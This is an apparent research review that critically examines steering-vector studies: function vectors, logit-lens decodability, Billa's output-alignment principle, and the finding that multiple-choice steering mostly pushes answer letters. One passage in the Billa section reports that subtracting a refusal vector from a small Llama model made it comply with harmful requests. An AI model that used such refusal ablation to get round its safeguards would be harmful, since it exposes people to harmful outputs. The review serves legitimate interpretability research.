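Fixed boosts can therefore get both answers right only if the unsteered model already prefers giving the opposite to repeating the word in the prompt, on average over the pair. In that case, the boosts could help by raising both words above unrelated tokens. But the model probably lacks this preference for many pairs when given a bare prompt like "Q: big A:", which doesn't indicate that the task is to give opposites.

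Todd and colleagues make a related argument about word embeddings. If adding v turned the embedding of "big" into that of "small", adding v again would have to turn "small" back into "big". Then 2v = 0, so v is zero. This rules out a fixed offset between embeddings, but v could still work by boosting logits that already depend on the prompt.

### Rebuilding a vector from its words

To find out whether the promoted words were enough, Todd and colleagues applied GPT-J's output matrix to each function vector and turned the scores into a probability for every token. They then optimized new vectors to match these probabilities, one version for only the top 100 tokens and another for all 50,000 or so. The table compares the vectors' accuracy, in percent, with no examples in the prompt.

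| Task | Tokens the original favors most | Original | Rebuilt from top 100 | Rebuilt from all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | lesser, counterpart, wrong, negate | 48.2 | 4.8 | 39.6 |
| Capitalize a word | Vanilla, Copy, Adapter, Actor | 70.5 | 5.7 | 51.5 |
| Country to capital | Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London | 83.2 | 58.1 | 29.0 |
| English to French | Unreadable fragments | 44.7 | 4.8 | 42.0 |
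| Present to past tense | received, changed, killed, answered | 19.7 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| Singular to plural | cards, stocks, helmets, items | 47.0 | 23.3 | 27.4 |

Four of the six original vectors favor the kind of words the task calls for. The antonym vector favors words that suggest reversal, and the French vector favors nothing recognizable, yet both steer about as well as the plural vector.

The selected heads attend mainly to the answers in the worked examples, so their average output should contain something those answers have in common. This likely explains why the lists are readable. The match with capital cities, for example, may be a by-product of the prompts.

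Matching the original vector's top 100 tokens was usually not enough to reproduce its effect. The rebuilt antonym vector promotes the same words as the original but is almost useless. Capitals are the main exception, perhaps because the dataset has only 197 countries. The top 100 tokens may therefore include many of the right answers, whereas an antonym can be almost any common word. Boosting a class of answers may explain part of the effect for capitals. But later layers could also respond to the rebuilt vector, so its 58.1% score does not show that it acts directly on the output.

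The last column is harder to interpret. Todd and colleagues conclude that function vectors contain information beyond their output vocabulary. That is reasonable if the output vocabulary means only the top words, but it can't be true if it means the probabilities of all tokens. If the unembedding vectors span the space, even after centering, then matching every token's probability exactly determines the normalized vector. Only the original vector's length and the average of its entries can still vary, because GPT-J's final normalization removes both.

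The rebuilt vectors must therefore have lost accuracy through small errors in the match or those two free quantities. The optimization can easily leave small errors because it weights tokens by their probability and hardly penalizes mistakes on unlikely ones. For capitals, the full match did worse than the top-100 match, but the standard deviations were 15 and 18.5 points, so this reversal may be noise.

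### Adding the same vector later

Adding the same function vector at different layers is a simpler test and gives better evidence about how the vector affects the output. Todd and colleagues found large effects at early and middle layers but almost none at late ones. In the largest Llama 2, accuracy dropped sharply when the vector was added after layer 48 of 80.

The layer at which a fixed vector is added changes its direct effect only by changing the size of the final state. If function vectors worked by directly promoting certain words, adding them late should work about as well as adding them early. Adding them late fails, which suggests that most of the effect of adding them early is indirect. A weak direct effect could still go unnoticed, because accuracy changes only when a different token becomes the most likely one.

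This comparison requires adding the same vector at every layer. Researchers usually compute a separate difference of means for each layer, so changing the layer also changes the vector.

### Twelve tasks in six models

*Steerable but Not Decodable*, by Mohammed Suhail Nadaf, extends these tests to 12 tasks and to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. The tasks include antonyms, capitals, past tenses, the colors of objects and the first letters of words. Nadaf built the function vectors from a difference of means instead of selected heads, subtracting the average state after a bare question from the average state after a prompt with five examples.

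Each task had eight templates, such as "The capital of {X} is" and "What is the capital of {X}?". A vector from one template can be applied to any of the other seven, which gives 56 pairs per task and 4,032 in total. Most vectors transferred well. In the base Llama model, antonym vectors reached 74% on both their own template and the others. The largest drop in that model was for English to Spanish, from 83% to 66%. A vector that works across such different wordings probably does more than reproduce the phrasing of its source prompts.

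Even for vectors that steered with more than 90% accuracy, the top tokens made no sense together. Those for the past-tense vector included "deo", "aber" and "aday". On average, correct answers made up 0.3% to 3.5% of the top 50 tokens, depending on the model. The first-letter vector was a partial exception. In the base Llama model, about 82% of its top tokens were relevant to the task, mostly single characters, but they were not the correct letters for the inputs.

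GPT-J's past-tense vector did favor past-tense verbs, so readability doesn't depend only on the task. Nadaf used other models and took the difference of whole states, often at early layers, where the output matrix tends to give poor readings of any vector. Any of these differences might explain why Nadaf's lists were unreadable, but the vectors still steered.

### Steerable and decodable

Nadaf also tests whether the logit lens can read the right answer from the model's *unsteered* hidden states after a bare question. This is separate from alignment, which concerns the vector itself. The answer counts as decodable if, at some layer, its first token is among the top ten for more than 10% of inputs, and a task counts as steerable if the vector gives more than 10% accuracy. Each of the 12 tasks in each of the six models is one case.

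| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens does not find the answer | 10 | 1 |

Nadaf expected to find cases where the answer could be read with the lens but not produced by steering. Only three cases fit this, while ten showed the reverse. Nadaf highlights capitals in the base Llama model, where steering with a layer 4 vector gave 88% accuracy with one template, although the answer could never be read with the lens for more than 5.6% of inputs.

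In most cases, though, steering and decoding succeed together, and the ten exceptions are less surprising than they sound. If the unsteered model won't give the capital, its states need not favor the capital at any layer, and a vector can change that without using a hidden channel. Failing to find the answer before steering is also no evidence of which words the vector promotes.

The paper defines successful steering by average accuracy over templates, but its published counts match the accuracy on each task's best template. For example, it counts naming a word's broader category in the base Llama model among the ten cases that can be steered but not decoded, although accuracy there averages 8.5%, below the threshold. Applying the stated rule gives 9 such cases, and 8 that can be decoded but not steered, instead of 10 and 3. This recount holds steering to a stricter standard than the lens,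 whose scores also seem to come from the best template. Even so, the finding that some cases can be steered but not decoded is much more secure than the finding that the reverse is rare.

Steering has another advantage in this comparison because Nadaf reports accuracy at the best layer and the best of at least eight strengths, on 50 test questions. Six right answers are enough to pass the threshold. With hundreds of combinations to choose from, a few borderline cases could pass by luck, but luck can't explain 88%.

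The paper also states that steering matches or beats the lens for every task on every model. Its detailed results include exceptions, such as English to Spanish in the base Mistral model, where the lens found the answer for every input and steering found it for 92%.

### Late decoding and better decoders

Steering worked best at layers well before those where the lens could decode the answer. In the base Llama model, the best layer for plurals averaged 8, while the lens first passed the threshold at layer 24. The median gap was 12 layers across all cases where both numbers exist. We would expect such a gap if the vector starts a computation that takes many layers to finish. But the plain lens would also miss an answer that early layers represent in different coordinates.

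A tuned lens addresses this problem by learning a correction for each layer. Nadaf trained one that could rescale and shift each coordinate, but it made the answer readable in only 1 of 14 cases. The total is 14 rather than 10 because some cases are classified differently. At least one of the extra cases is the task of reversing a sentence's sentiment, which is measured more leniently in the main table.

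The restriction on the lens makes its failure weaker evidence, although the paper presents it as stronger, because a more limited decoder can miss more. This lens can't undo a rotation, which mixes coordinates, so it doesn't test the most obvious way the coordinates might differ.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* also reports results for a small neural network trained to predict answers from the unsteered states. Nadaf tested it on new inputs and compared it with a control network trained on shuffled answers. The network recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. In those cases, the unsteered states contained the answer in a form that the output matrix couldn't decode.

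The paper describes the other five as invisible to every decoder, but three of them are object colors, where the test has almost no power. The dataset contains only about eight colors, so ten guesses can cover nearly all of them even if the network has learned nothing about the object. The control networks accordingly scored 88% to 99%.

The network also failed where the answer was clearly readable. For past tenses in the base Gemma model, it scored 0% while the plain lens scored 67%. It probably failed because many of the test answers were not among the answers it was trained on. Its failure on the other two cases, synonyms and first letters, is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent.

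### Mistral, Llama and Gemma

Nadaf then applied the lens to steered states. For object colors in the instruction-tuned Mistral model, steering raised the lens score from 1.2% to 91.8%. In the Llama and Gemma models, the score barely changed on tasks that were steerable but not decodable. The paper suggests that Mistral's vectors write answers in a form the output matrix can read, while Llama's and Gemma's redirect attention or later computation without leaving a readable trace.

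But the lens results don't fit this explanation. After the last layer, the lens performs the model's own next-token calculation. If the steered Llama model had answered with the capital as its next token 88% of the time, the lens would have found the capital there at least that often. Its highest score after steering, across all later layers and templates, was 7.8%.

A mismatch in scoring could explain the difference. Steering counts as correct if the answer appears anywhere in the first five tokens, while the lens test checks only whether the answer's first token could come next. The model might write a line break or "the city of" before the capital. The lens test may also have used the wrong version of the token, since "Paris" with and without a leading space are different tokens. Whatever the reason, these results can't show that the model reaches the answer without the output matrix,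 because it uses that matrix to produce every token.

The split between model families is also less clear than the summary suggests. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, steering raised the lens score for capitals by only about 8 points. In both Llama models, tasks where steering worked better generally showed larger changes under the lens, with correlations above 0.8.

### Instructions, answers and formats

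Nadaf concludes that function vectors encode computational instructions and not answers. It is true almost by definition that they don't encode answers, since the same vector has to work for France and Japan and can't contain both answers. The claim that they encode instructions needs more evidence, because the vector could also work by changing the format of the answer.

Every template in the study already indicates the task, with phrases such as "the capital of" or "past tense". The base Llama model gave the right capital only 8% of the time without examples, but 84% of the time with five. It can evidently produce most of the capitals, and without examples it may have continued "The capital of France is" with a description of the city. A vector that encoded "answer in one word" would fix this without identifying any task. Unsteered accuracy also closely predicted steered accuracy, with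 correlations of 0.73 to 0.87 across tasks. A useful check would be to add the antonym vector to questions about capitals. If accuracy rose, the vector would be at least partly supplying a format.

Todd and colleagues provide better evidence that vectors act as instructions, because their bare prompts contain only a word and a place for the answer. In their full-sentence prompts, the choice of task must also have come from the vector, because similar sentences led to different tasks. After "The word 'limitless', means", GPT-J normally continued with "without limits", but with the antonym vector it wrote "finite". With the French vector, it completed the same kind of sentence about "sky" with "ciel".

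Function vectors can sometimes be combined to make a vector for a new task. One combined vector was the vector for naming the capital of the first country in a list, minus the vector for copying the first item, plus the vector for copying the last. With it, GPT-J named the capital of the last country 60% of the time, compared with 15% for a vector taken directly from examples of that task and 32% for ten examples in the prompt. The method failed for other tasks, including translation, where accuracy with the combined vector was only 6%.

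A later experiment suggests that the instruction may reach subsequent layers as a description of the task. *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-tuned Function Vectors* (2026) adds a function vector to attention outputs from a blank prompt, passes the sum through the next layer and the last layer, and reads off the favored tokens. For the antonym vector, these include "opposite" and "oppos". After further training, the vector for plurals favors "plural". These tokens describe the task, but they aren't the answers the steered model gives. If the antonym vector worked by promoting "opposite", the model would give that answer to every question.

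## Predicting which concepts can be steered from their output alignment

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, by Jayadev Billa, makes the strongest case that alignment explains steering. It argues that difference-of-means steering works when the right answers can already be decoded from the residual stream with the output matrix, and fails when they can't. Function vectors seem to contradict this, since they often steer well where the answer can't be decoded with the logit lens.

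### Lens accuracy and the output-alignment principle

Billa starts with a set of prompts that each have one right next token, such as "Paris is the capital of", which should continue with "France". The measure applies the logit lens to each prompt's unsteered state at one layer and counts how often the right token comes out on top:

lens accuracy at layer ℓ = share of prompts where the right token has the highest lens score at layer ℓ

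This needs no training and no steering vector. The link to steering is what Billa calls the output-alignment principle. Write C for the final normalization followed by the output matrix. For a steering vector d,

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

so steering should succeed when C(d) gives the target token a high score.

The approximation leaves out every layer between the steered one and the output, so it includes only the direct effect of steering. This is reasonable one or two layers from the end, but using it at layer 10 would mean assuming that the indirect effect through later layers is small, when we want to find out whether it is.

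### Five tasks and 24 pairs of answers

Billa first studied five families of prompts in Gemma 2 2B: arithmetic, geography, sequences such as the days of the week, word changes such as opposites and plurals, and analogies. Each family had one target answer, such as "Spanish" for geography. The steering vector was the average state on prompts with that answer minus the average on the family's other prompts. The steering effect was the rise in the target token's probability when this vector was added on the other prompts. Some of these averages are rough because only three analogy prompts and four word-change prompts had the target answer.

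For every family, lens accuracy was zero in the first 16 of Gemma's 26 layers, then rose sharply to a peak between 28% and 71%. Across layers, the rank correlation between lens accuracy and the steering effect was between 0.72 and 0.87.

Across these uncontrolled families, the correlation between a concept's lens accuracy and its steerability was only 0.18 and not significant. Billa attributes this to differences between families in the number of possible answers, the number of target prompts and the format. To control for these, Billa built 25 families with a common format and two possible answers each, such as Europe or Asia, solid or liquid, and even or odd. Each answer had about 88 prompts. Up to 24 of these families were usable for steering, depending on the model. The table gives the correlation between a concept's peak lens accuracy and its largest steering effect.

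| Model | All controlled concepts | Concepts with peak lens accuracy above 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.86 | 0.50 (9 concepts) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.86 | 0.52 (12 concepts) |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.86 | 0.93 (10 concepts) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.90 | 0.86 (13 concepts) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.91 | 0.84 (14 concepts) |

In Pythia and Gemma, much of the correlation comes from concepts that score near zero on both measures. In the other models, excluding these concepts weakens the correlation only a little.

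The 0.18 figure comes from too few families to show that the relationship disappears in less controlled conditions. Still, the strong correlations were measured across concepts that share a format, and the concepts someone chooses between in practice will rarely share one.

Billa also tested the principle more directly, using the target token's score in C(d). That score correlated with the steering effect at 0.73 in Gemma, 0.78 in the smaller Qwen model and 0.84 in Pythia. Lens accuracy predicted the effect better in all three, which is surprising because C(d) describes the vector itself. The reason may be that the normalization in C removes the vector's length, which the steering effect depends on.

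The lens gave the right answer for 27% of the parity (even-or-odd) prompts, but steering toward "odd" did almost nothing. More than 13,000 tokens scored higher than "odd" in C(d), so this case supports the principle that output alignment predicts steering, but counts against lens accuracy as a measure. The paper also lists gender ("he" or "she") as a failure, with an effect of 0.012. However, its table of concepts gives 0.151, the third-largest effect in Gemma, so it is unclear whether steering failed for gender.

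Lens accuracy can also be high when the lens can't tell a concept's values apart. If a concept has two equally common answers, such as even or odd, a lens that always favored "even" would be right half the time. In Gemma, no controlled concept scored above 50%, and the two highest, gender and plant or animal, were just below it. Some of these scores may reflect only that the model is about to write one of the two words.

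### The predictor and the outcome share a term

When a steering vector is a difference of means, its dot product with a token's unembedding vector equals the difference between the token's average lens scores on the two sets of prompts. If the lens ranks the right answer first on most prompts, the target token scores high on its own prompts and lower on the rest, so this difference is large. The difference also determines how much steering directly changes the target's logit, and this direct effect contributes to the outcome, the rise in the target's probability. Lens accuracy is therefore a rough measure of part of the outcome, so we would expect the two to correlate positively even if later layers did nothing.

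The direct push is still part of what steering does, but the correlation doesn't show how large a part. If later layers amplified the direct effect so that the total effect on the logit was 20 times as large for every concept, the two would correlate perfectly, even though the direct route supplied only 5% of the total. Holding later layers fixed or removing the aligned component would give an estimate of the direct share, but Billa does neither.

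Billa's method of building the vectors probably makes that share large. In the target prompts, the target word should come next, so a vector from a late layer carries that prediction. In one demonstration, 20 prompts had the answer "Paris" and 20 had the answer "London". Adding the difference between the two sets' average activations at Gemma's layer 22 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Lens accuracy at that layer was 20%. At layer 13, in the middle of the network, it was zero, and the vector changed none of the completions shown. A small OLMo 2 model showed the same pattern.

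The vector could produce all of this by making the word "Paris" more likely. Once the model has written "Paris", it continues with text that fits, much as Qwen went on to solve problems after writing "To". Asking the steered model which river flows past Big Ben would be more informative. If it answered "the Seine", that would be harder to explain by a boost to "Paris", though the vector might also promote related names.

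*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) reduces the problem of the shared term by adding a separate outcome. Arad and colleagues amplified one sparse autoencoder feature at a time on a neutral prompt and scored how much this promoted the feature's own top logit-lens tokens. High-scoring features also produced more of those tokens in longer text, but that is nearly the same measurement. The separate outcome was the grade that steered text received on the AxBench benchmark. Keeping only high-scoring features raised this grade from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. A feature that promotes its own top tokens therefore seems to steer better. However, the neutral-prompt test runs the whole steered model, so its score includes whatever later layers add.

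### Depth and length

Lens accuracy and steering effects both increase toward the end of the network, so they could be correlated only because both depend on depth. Billa therefore calculated the correlation with layer number held fixed. It fell to 0.51 across all five families, and for geography alone it was 0.37 and no longer significant.

That calculation removes only a straight-line trend, but lens accuracy stays at zero for most of the network and then climbs. If two quantities both switched from 0 to 1 at layer 20, their correlation would still be exactly 1 after controlling for layer number, whatever the cause. The paper's permutation test has the same weakness, because shuffling the steering effects across layers also destroys the depth trend. A better check uses only the layers where lens accuracy is above zero. Billa reports that the correlation stays positive there, and that layer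 number alone doesn't distinguish effective layers from ineffective ones.

The paper compares ways to choose a layer and shows how much depth matters in practice. The table gives the rise in the target token's probability in Gemma.

| Family | Best layer | Layer with highest lens accuracy | Always layer 24 | Layer with best trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
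| Word change | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | not tested |
| Analogy | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | not tested |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

Choosing the layer by lens accuracy gives the best layer or one almost as good every time, if we exclude the last layer, where the lens gives anomalous results. But always steering at the next-to-last layer works just as well for three families and only somewhat worse for the others, so most of the benefit comes from steering late.

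Billa also tried a tuned lens, which decoded the answers a few layers earlier but predicted steering less well. For analogies, steering at the layer selected with the tuned lens gave 8% of the best effect. Billa attributes this to steering acting through the output matrix itself, not a corrected version of it, which fits the direct route. However, any measure that peaked a few layers too early would have done badly in this test.

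Vector length is another possible confounder. Billa adds each vector at its natural length, and the lengths vary widely. Of ten examples listed for Gemma, arithmetic has the longest vector at 149, while parity has a length of 13.9 and natural or artificial 2.4. The last two are the ones that barely steered. Across the ten, the rank correlation with the steering effect works out to 0.68 for length and 0.55 for lens accuracy, but ten selected examples can't settle which is the better predictor. Some concepts may have failed partly because their vectors were too short, and rescaling all vectors to the same length would test this.

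### Concepts the model already handles well

As expected, peak lens accuracy was high for questions that the model answers well, because the logit lens gives the model's own prediction when applied after the last layer. At each family's best layer, the lens gave the right answer on 47% to 95% of the prompts that Gemma answered correctly, and on 0% to 17% of the others.

The steering effect also depends on the model's existing predictions, since the same logit increase adds much less to a tiny probability than to a moderate one. If the model would hardly ever write "artificial" after a prompt, the word won't appear in the logit lens results, and even a good steering vector will barely change its probability. Both would be true whether the vector worked directly or through later layers. For function vectors, unsteered accuracy predicted steered accuracy well without the logit lens.

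A comparison between models suggests the same. Lens accuracy in Gemma predicted steering effects in Llama 3.1 8B with a correlation of 0.88, almost as high as the 0.91 for Llama's own lens accuracy. Billa proposes using this to screen concepts on a small model and save compute, which seems sensible. But Gemma's output matrix can't affect what happens inside Llama. Models trained on similar text may well align the same concepts with their outputs, so this result doesn't refute the principle. Still, it means that most of the predictive power comes from something the models share, and an obvious candidate is how readily they give the right answers. Measuring the effect in logits and controlling for the target's starting probability would help separate the explanations.

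### Three regimes

To explain why steering fails, Billa combines lens accuracy with a small neural network trained to correct the hidden state before the output matrix reads it. This gives three regimes:

- When even the network can't find the answer, the concept is not yet in the residual stream, and no steering method can work.
- When the network finds the answer but the lens doesn't, the concept is present but not aligned with the output. Difference-of-means steering fails, though nonlinear methods might work.
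- When the lens finds the answer, difference-of-means steering works.

For geography in Gemma, the network reached 100% accuracy, compared with 28% for the lens. For sequences, it reached 91% by layer 5, well before the lens could decode any answers. But the network can continue "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday" just by recognizing "Wednesday" and learning which day comes next, so its success doesn't show that the model has computed "Thursday" by layer 5. In such cases, a difference of means might fail because the state doesn't contain the answer yet, rather than because the answer is misaligned. A control network trained on shuffled answers, like the one in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, would show how much the network can learn by itself.

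The regimes summarize correlations in a few models, but other work has sometimes overstated what they show. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) tried 29 ways of steering a model away from a type of reasoning error on medical questions, and none helped. Liu links this to Billa's framework and describes some concepts in it as provably out of reach of linear steering, but Billa offers no such proof. Liu's own results suggest a different obstacle, since the error direction mostly coincided with a general direction for right and wrong answers, making it hard to change one without disturbing the other.

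### The failed probe and steering at middle layers

Billa uses the trained probe in the layer-choice table to argue that steering depends on alignment with the output rather than on separability alone. The probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect. For sequences, the layer where the probe was most accurate was almost useless for steering.

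This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The probe's layer gave 87% of the best effect for arithmetic and 40% for geography. The accuracy figure may not mean much either, because only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the target answer, "November". If the probe had to separate those from the rest, as the paper's description suggests, a probe that always answered "not November" would be 97.7% accurate.

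Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, give better evidence that classifying and steering call for different directions. They compared directions ranging from a classifier's to the plain difference of means, with side effects on unrelated text held equal. For truthfulness and sentiment, in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for classification. In their main experiments, they steered a little less than halfway through each network, a depth at which the lens found no answers in Billa's tasks.

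Billa's own demonstration with refusal also worked from about the middle of the network onward. Subtracting a refusal vector from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model made it comply with harmful requests. Refusal has no single right token, so lens accuracy isn't defined for it, and Billa instead measured how well the vector separated harmful from harmless prompts. This separation correlated with the steering effect at 0.945. The demonstration therefore tests separability rather than output alignment, and it shows that separability can guide the choice of layer, which the probe result was supposed to rule out.

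Other researchers have predicted steering without using the output matrix. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, compared the distance between two groups of hidden states with the spread inside each group. Across 38 datasets, this ratio correlated with steerability at 0.69 to 0.82 in six models, and at 0.74 overall after controlling for layer. Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TopoSteer*, choose layers by how widely the differences between paired prompts are scattered. When they steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model toward conscientiousness, layer 15 of 32 worked, but steering at many other layers gave worse results than no steering. Both papers measure the model's choices on questions with fixed answer options, so their figures aren't comparable with Billa's. Bhattarai and Alhanai also warn that a third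 factor may cause both separation and steerability. The same could equally be true of lens accuracy and steerability.

### Can this be true alongside the function-vector results?

According to Billa's guidelines, difference-of-means steering will have negligible effects if peak lens accuracy is below 5%. Nadaf's function vectors are also differences of means, and several break this rule or come very close, so Billa's framework does not hold for all such vectors. For example, the vector for capitals steered the base Llama 3.1 8B model well, although the lens rarely had the right answer even in its top ten. A trained network could find many of the answers, and under the framework this is a case where difference-of-means steering should fail.

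The two sets of experiments ask different things of a vector, though.

| | Billa | Nadaf |
|---|---|---|
| Vector | Prompts with the target answer minus prompts with other answers | Prompts with worked examples minus bare prompts |
| Purpose | Promote one fixed word | Bring out a different right answer for each input |
| Best layers | Mostly the last quarter of the network | Often the first half |
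| Success | Rise in the probability of the next token | Right answer within the first few tokens |
| Prompts for the lens | Mostly ones the model answers correctly | Bare prompts, which the model often answers wrongly |

The last row explains much of the disagreement. In the same Llama model, Billa found a peak lens accuracy of 68% on geography. The questions differed somewhat from Nadaf's and included prompts like "Paris is the capital of", which lead naturally to the answer. Nadaf's included "capital(France) =", and without examples in the prompt, the model rarely gave the right capital. Lens accuracy depends on whether the prompts get the model to do the task, so it is not a fixed property of a concept.

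With five examples in the prompt, the same model named most of the capitals correctly. The lens would decode most of those answers by the last layer, so lens accuracy on these prompts would have correctly predicted that capitals can be steered. But that accuracy would reflect the model's ability to name the capitals rather than the vector's alignment with their unembedding vectors. Choosing a layer by lens accuracy would also have meant adding the vector too late. The best layers for the capital vectors averaged 6.5 out of 32, and Todd and colleagues found that function vectors have almost no effect when added at late layers.

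Both results can therefore hold if vectors added at late layers for a particular answer work mainly by the direct route, while vectors added at early layers for a task work through later layers. The evidence about task vectors is stronger because it comes from moving the same vector between layers, whereas the evidence about answer vectors is still mostly correlational.

An experiment on a single model could test both by adding a "Paris" vector at layer 28 and a "name the capital" vector at layer 6, first normally and then with the outputs of all later layers fixed at their unsteered values. The "Paris" vector should keep most of its effect on the logits, and the capital vector should lose nearly all of its own. If the "Paris" vector lost its effect too, lens accuracy would predict steering well for some reason other than the one Billa gives.

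## Multiple-choice answers: steering the letter instead of the meaning

If the goal is to make a model write "Paris", a vector that promotes that word achieves it. But in a multiple-choice question, the model answers with a letter that has meaning only within that prompt. A vector that promotes "C" will seem to change the model's judgment as long as C stands for the intended answer.

Panickssery and colleagues built their steering vectors from questions followed by "A" or "B". The hidden states at the letter always separated into an "A" group and a "B" group, but they separated by behavior only from about a third of the way through the network. Randomizing which letter stands for the behavior should cancel the difference between the letters. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) did this for 40 datasets in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, but the vectors often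 still worked better when the intended answer had one particular letter, "A" for some datasets and "B" for others.

### Reassigning the letters

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors with one fixed assignment of letters to answers and then tested them with other assignments. In their main dataset, NormBank, the task is to judge whether a behavior is taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. For example, cooking food on a boat is expected of a chef but taboo for an engineer. The researchers paired situations like these and took the difference of mean activations at the last token of the prompt. In these prompts, A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected, so a vector from "taboo" to "expected" could equally be a vector from "A" to "C".

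They then kept the vector, layer and strength fixed and reassigned the letters in the test questions. Call the label that the vector should promote the target, and the label it should move away from the source. If Δ is the change in a letter's log-probability under steering, the two quantities to compare are

index effect = Δ(letter that originally meant the target) − Δ(letter that originally meant the source)

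meaning effect = Δ(letter that now means the target) − Δ(letter that now means the source)

For example, take the vector from "taboo" to "expected" and let A now mean expected, B taboo and C normal. Then

index effect = Δ(C) − Δ(A)

meaning effect = Δ(A) − Δ(B)

Suppose steering raises the log-probability of C by 2, lowers that of A by 1 and leaves that of B unchanged. The index effect is 3 and the meaning effect is −1, so a vector meant to promote "expected" has moved the model toward "taboo". If steering instead raised A by 2, lowered B by 1 and left C unchanged, the meaning effect would be 3 and the index effect −2.

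The table gives the results, averaged over four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and three pairs of labels. Gao and colleagues subtracted the average effect of random vectors of the same length.

| Meanings of A, B and C | Index effect | Meaning effect |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
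| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

With the original letters, steering multiplied the odds of the target against the source by about 100. Under the first reassignment, it still multiplied the odds of the original target letter by about 20, but it slightly lowered the odds of the label it was supposed to promote.

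The last three rows, where two labels trade letters, show roughly how much of the effect comes from pushing letters and how much from pushing meanings. Suppose the vector pushed only letters, raising the target letter as much as it lowered the source letter. The meaning effect would then be the negative of the index effect for the two labels that traded letters, and half the index effect for each of the other two pairs, so the three meaning effects would average to zero. By the same argument, the index effects would average to zero if the vector pushed only meanings. The average index effect therefore estimates the letter part, at about 3.6, and the average meaning effect estimates the meaning part, at about 0.9. Their sum, 4.5, is close to the 4.63 measured with the original letters. The meaning part varies a lot between rows, but on this estimate about four fifths of the original effect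 came from pushing letters.

### Other symbols and row orders

In those tests A was always in the first row, so the vector might have promoted a row instead of a letter. Gao and colleagues therefore combined all six assignments with all six row orders and three sets of symbols: A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3. C, Z and 3 share an index because each is third in its set. The researchers excluded combinations where the unsteered model couldn't reliably answer questions such as which symbol meant "taboo".

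| Model | Index effect | Meaning effect | Row effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.55 | 2.20 | 1.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.02 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.35 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

The index effect is larger than the row effect in every model, so row position can't explain the main result. Qwen is the exception on meaning, but its row effect is also large. When the rows stay fixed, its index and row effects together exceed its meaning effect, which probably explains why Qwen, too, favored the original letters in some of those tests.

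Changing the symbols weakened the index effect in every model. In Gemma, it fell from 3.36 with A/B/C to 0.28 with X/Y/Z and 0.42 with numbers. The vector is therefore mostly, but not entirely, specific to the letters used to build it, since increasing only the score of the token "C" would not raise "Z" over "X". Later layers may partly treat the last symbol in each set as third in a list, or the output vectors of these symbols may be similar.

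The index effect and its lead over the meaning effect hardly changed when Gao and colleagues kept only pairs that a model answered correctly under all six assignments. This makes it less likely that confusion about the new letters produced the pattern. Confusion was another possible explanation because the unsteered models classified only about half of the items correctly, where guessing would give a third.

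### From the middle layers to the late ones

The main tests applied steering about three quarters of the way through each network. Gao and colleagues repeated them at other depths, rescaling the vectors to equal length. The table shows how many percentage points the gap between two options' probabilities changed.

| Depth | Gain with original letters | Index effect after reassignment | Index effect minus meaning effect |
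|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.8 | 6.5 | −6.1 |
| 62.5% | 24.1 | 13.0 | 9.8 |
| 75% | 30.5 | 21.5 | 23.6 |
| 87.5% | 17.1 | 16.0 | 20.8 |

With the original letters, steering halfway through the model looks somewhat weaker than steering at 75% depth. But reassigning the letters shows that, at the halfway point, the meaning effect is larger than the letter effect. A researcher who chose the layer with the greatest gain on the original questions would have chosen the one where the effect of steering followed the letter most.

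Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) offer a possible reason in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*. They trained linear classifiers on the hidden states of two models answering multiple-choice questions. In middle layers, right after the last option, the classifiers could predict which option the model had chosen, even with the letters reassigned. They could predict the letter itself only in later layers, close to where the model writes it. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) similarly finds that one to three middle layers select the answer and later layers make its letter more likely.

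Neither study tested steering vectors, but their account fits the results in the table. If a vector changes the choice before the model attaches a letter to it, later layers can supply whichever letter labels that choice in the prompt. A vector added after the model has attached the letter can change little except the letter.

Gao and colleagues also built vectors from an earlier position, at the end of the scenario and before the question and options. These vectors had an index effect of only 0.4 points, compared with 21.8 for the usual ones, and a meaning effect of under 1 point. They hardly steered the model at all, so avoiding the answer options did not produce a better vector for the judgment.

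### Finding the directions that change the letter

To find out which part of the vector did the work, Gao and colleagues used gradients. For letters a and b, they computed

g = ∇[logit(a) − logit(b)]

with respect to the residual stream at the steered layer and the last token of the prompt. By the first-order formula, a small push αv changes the difference between the two logits by about α g · v.

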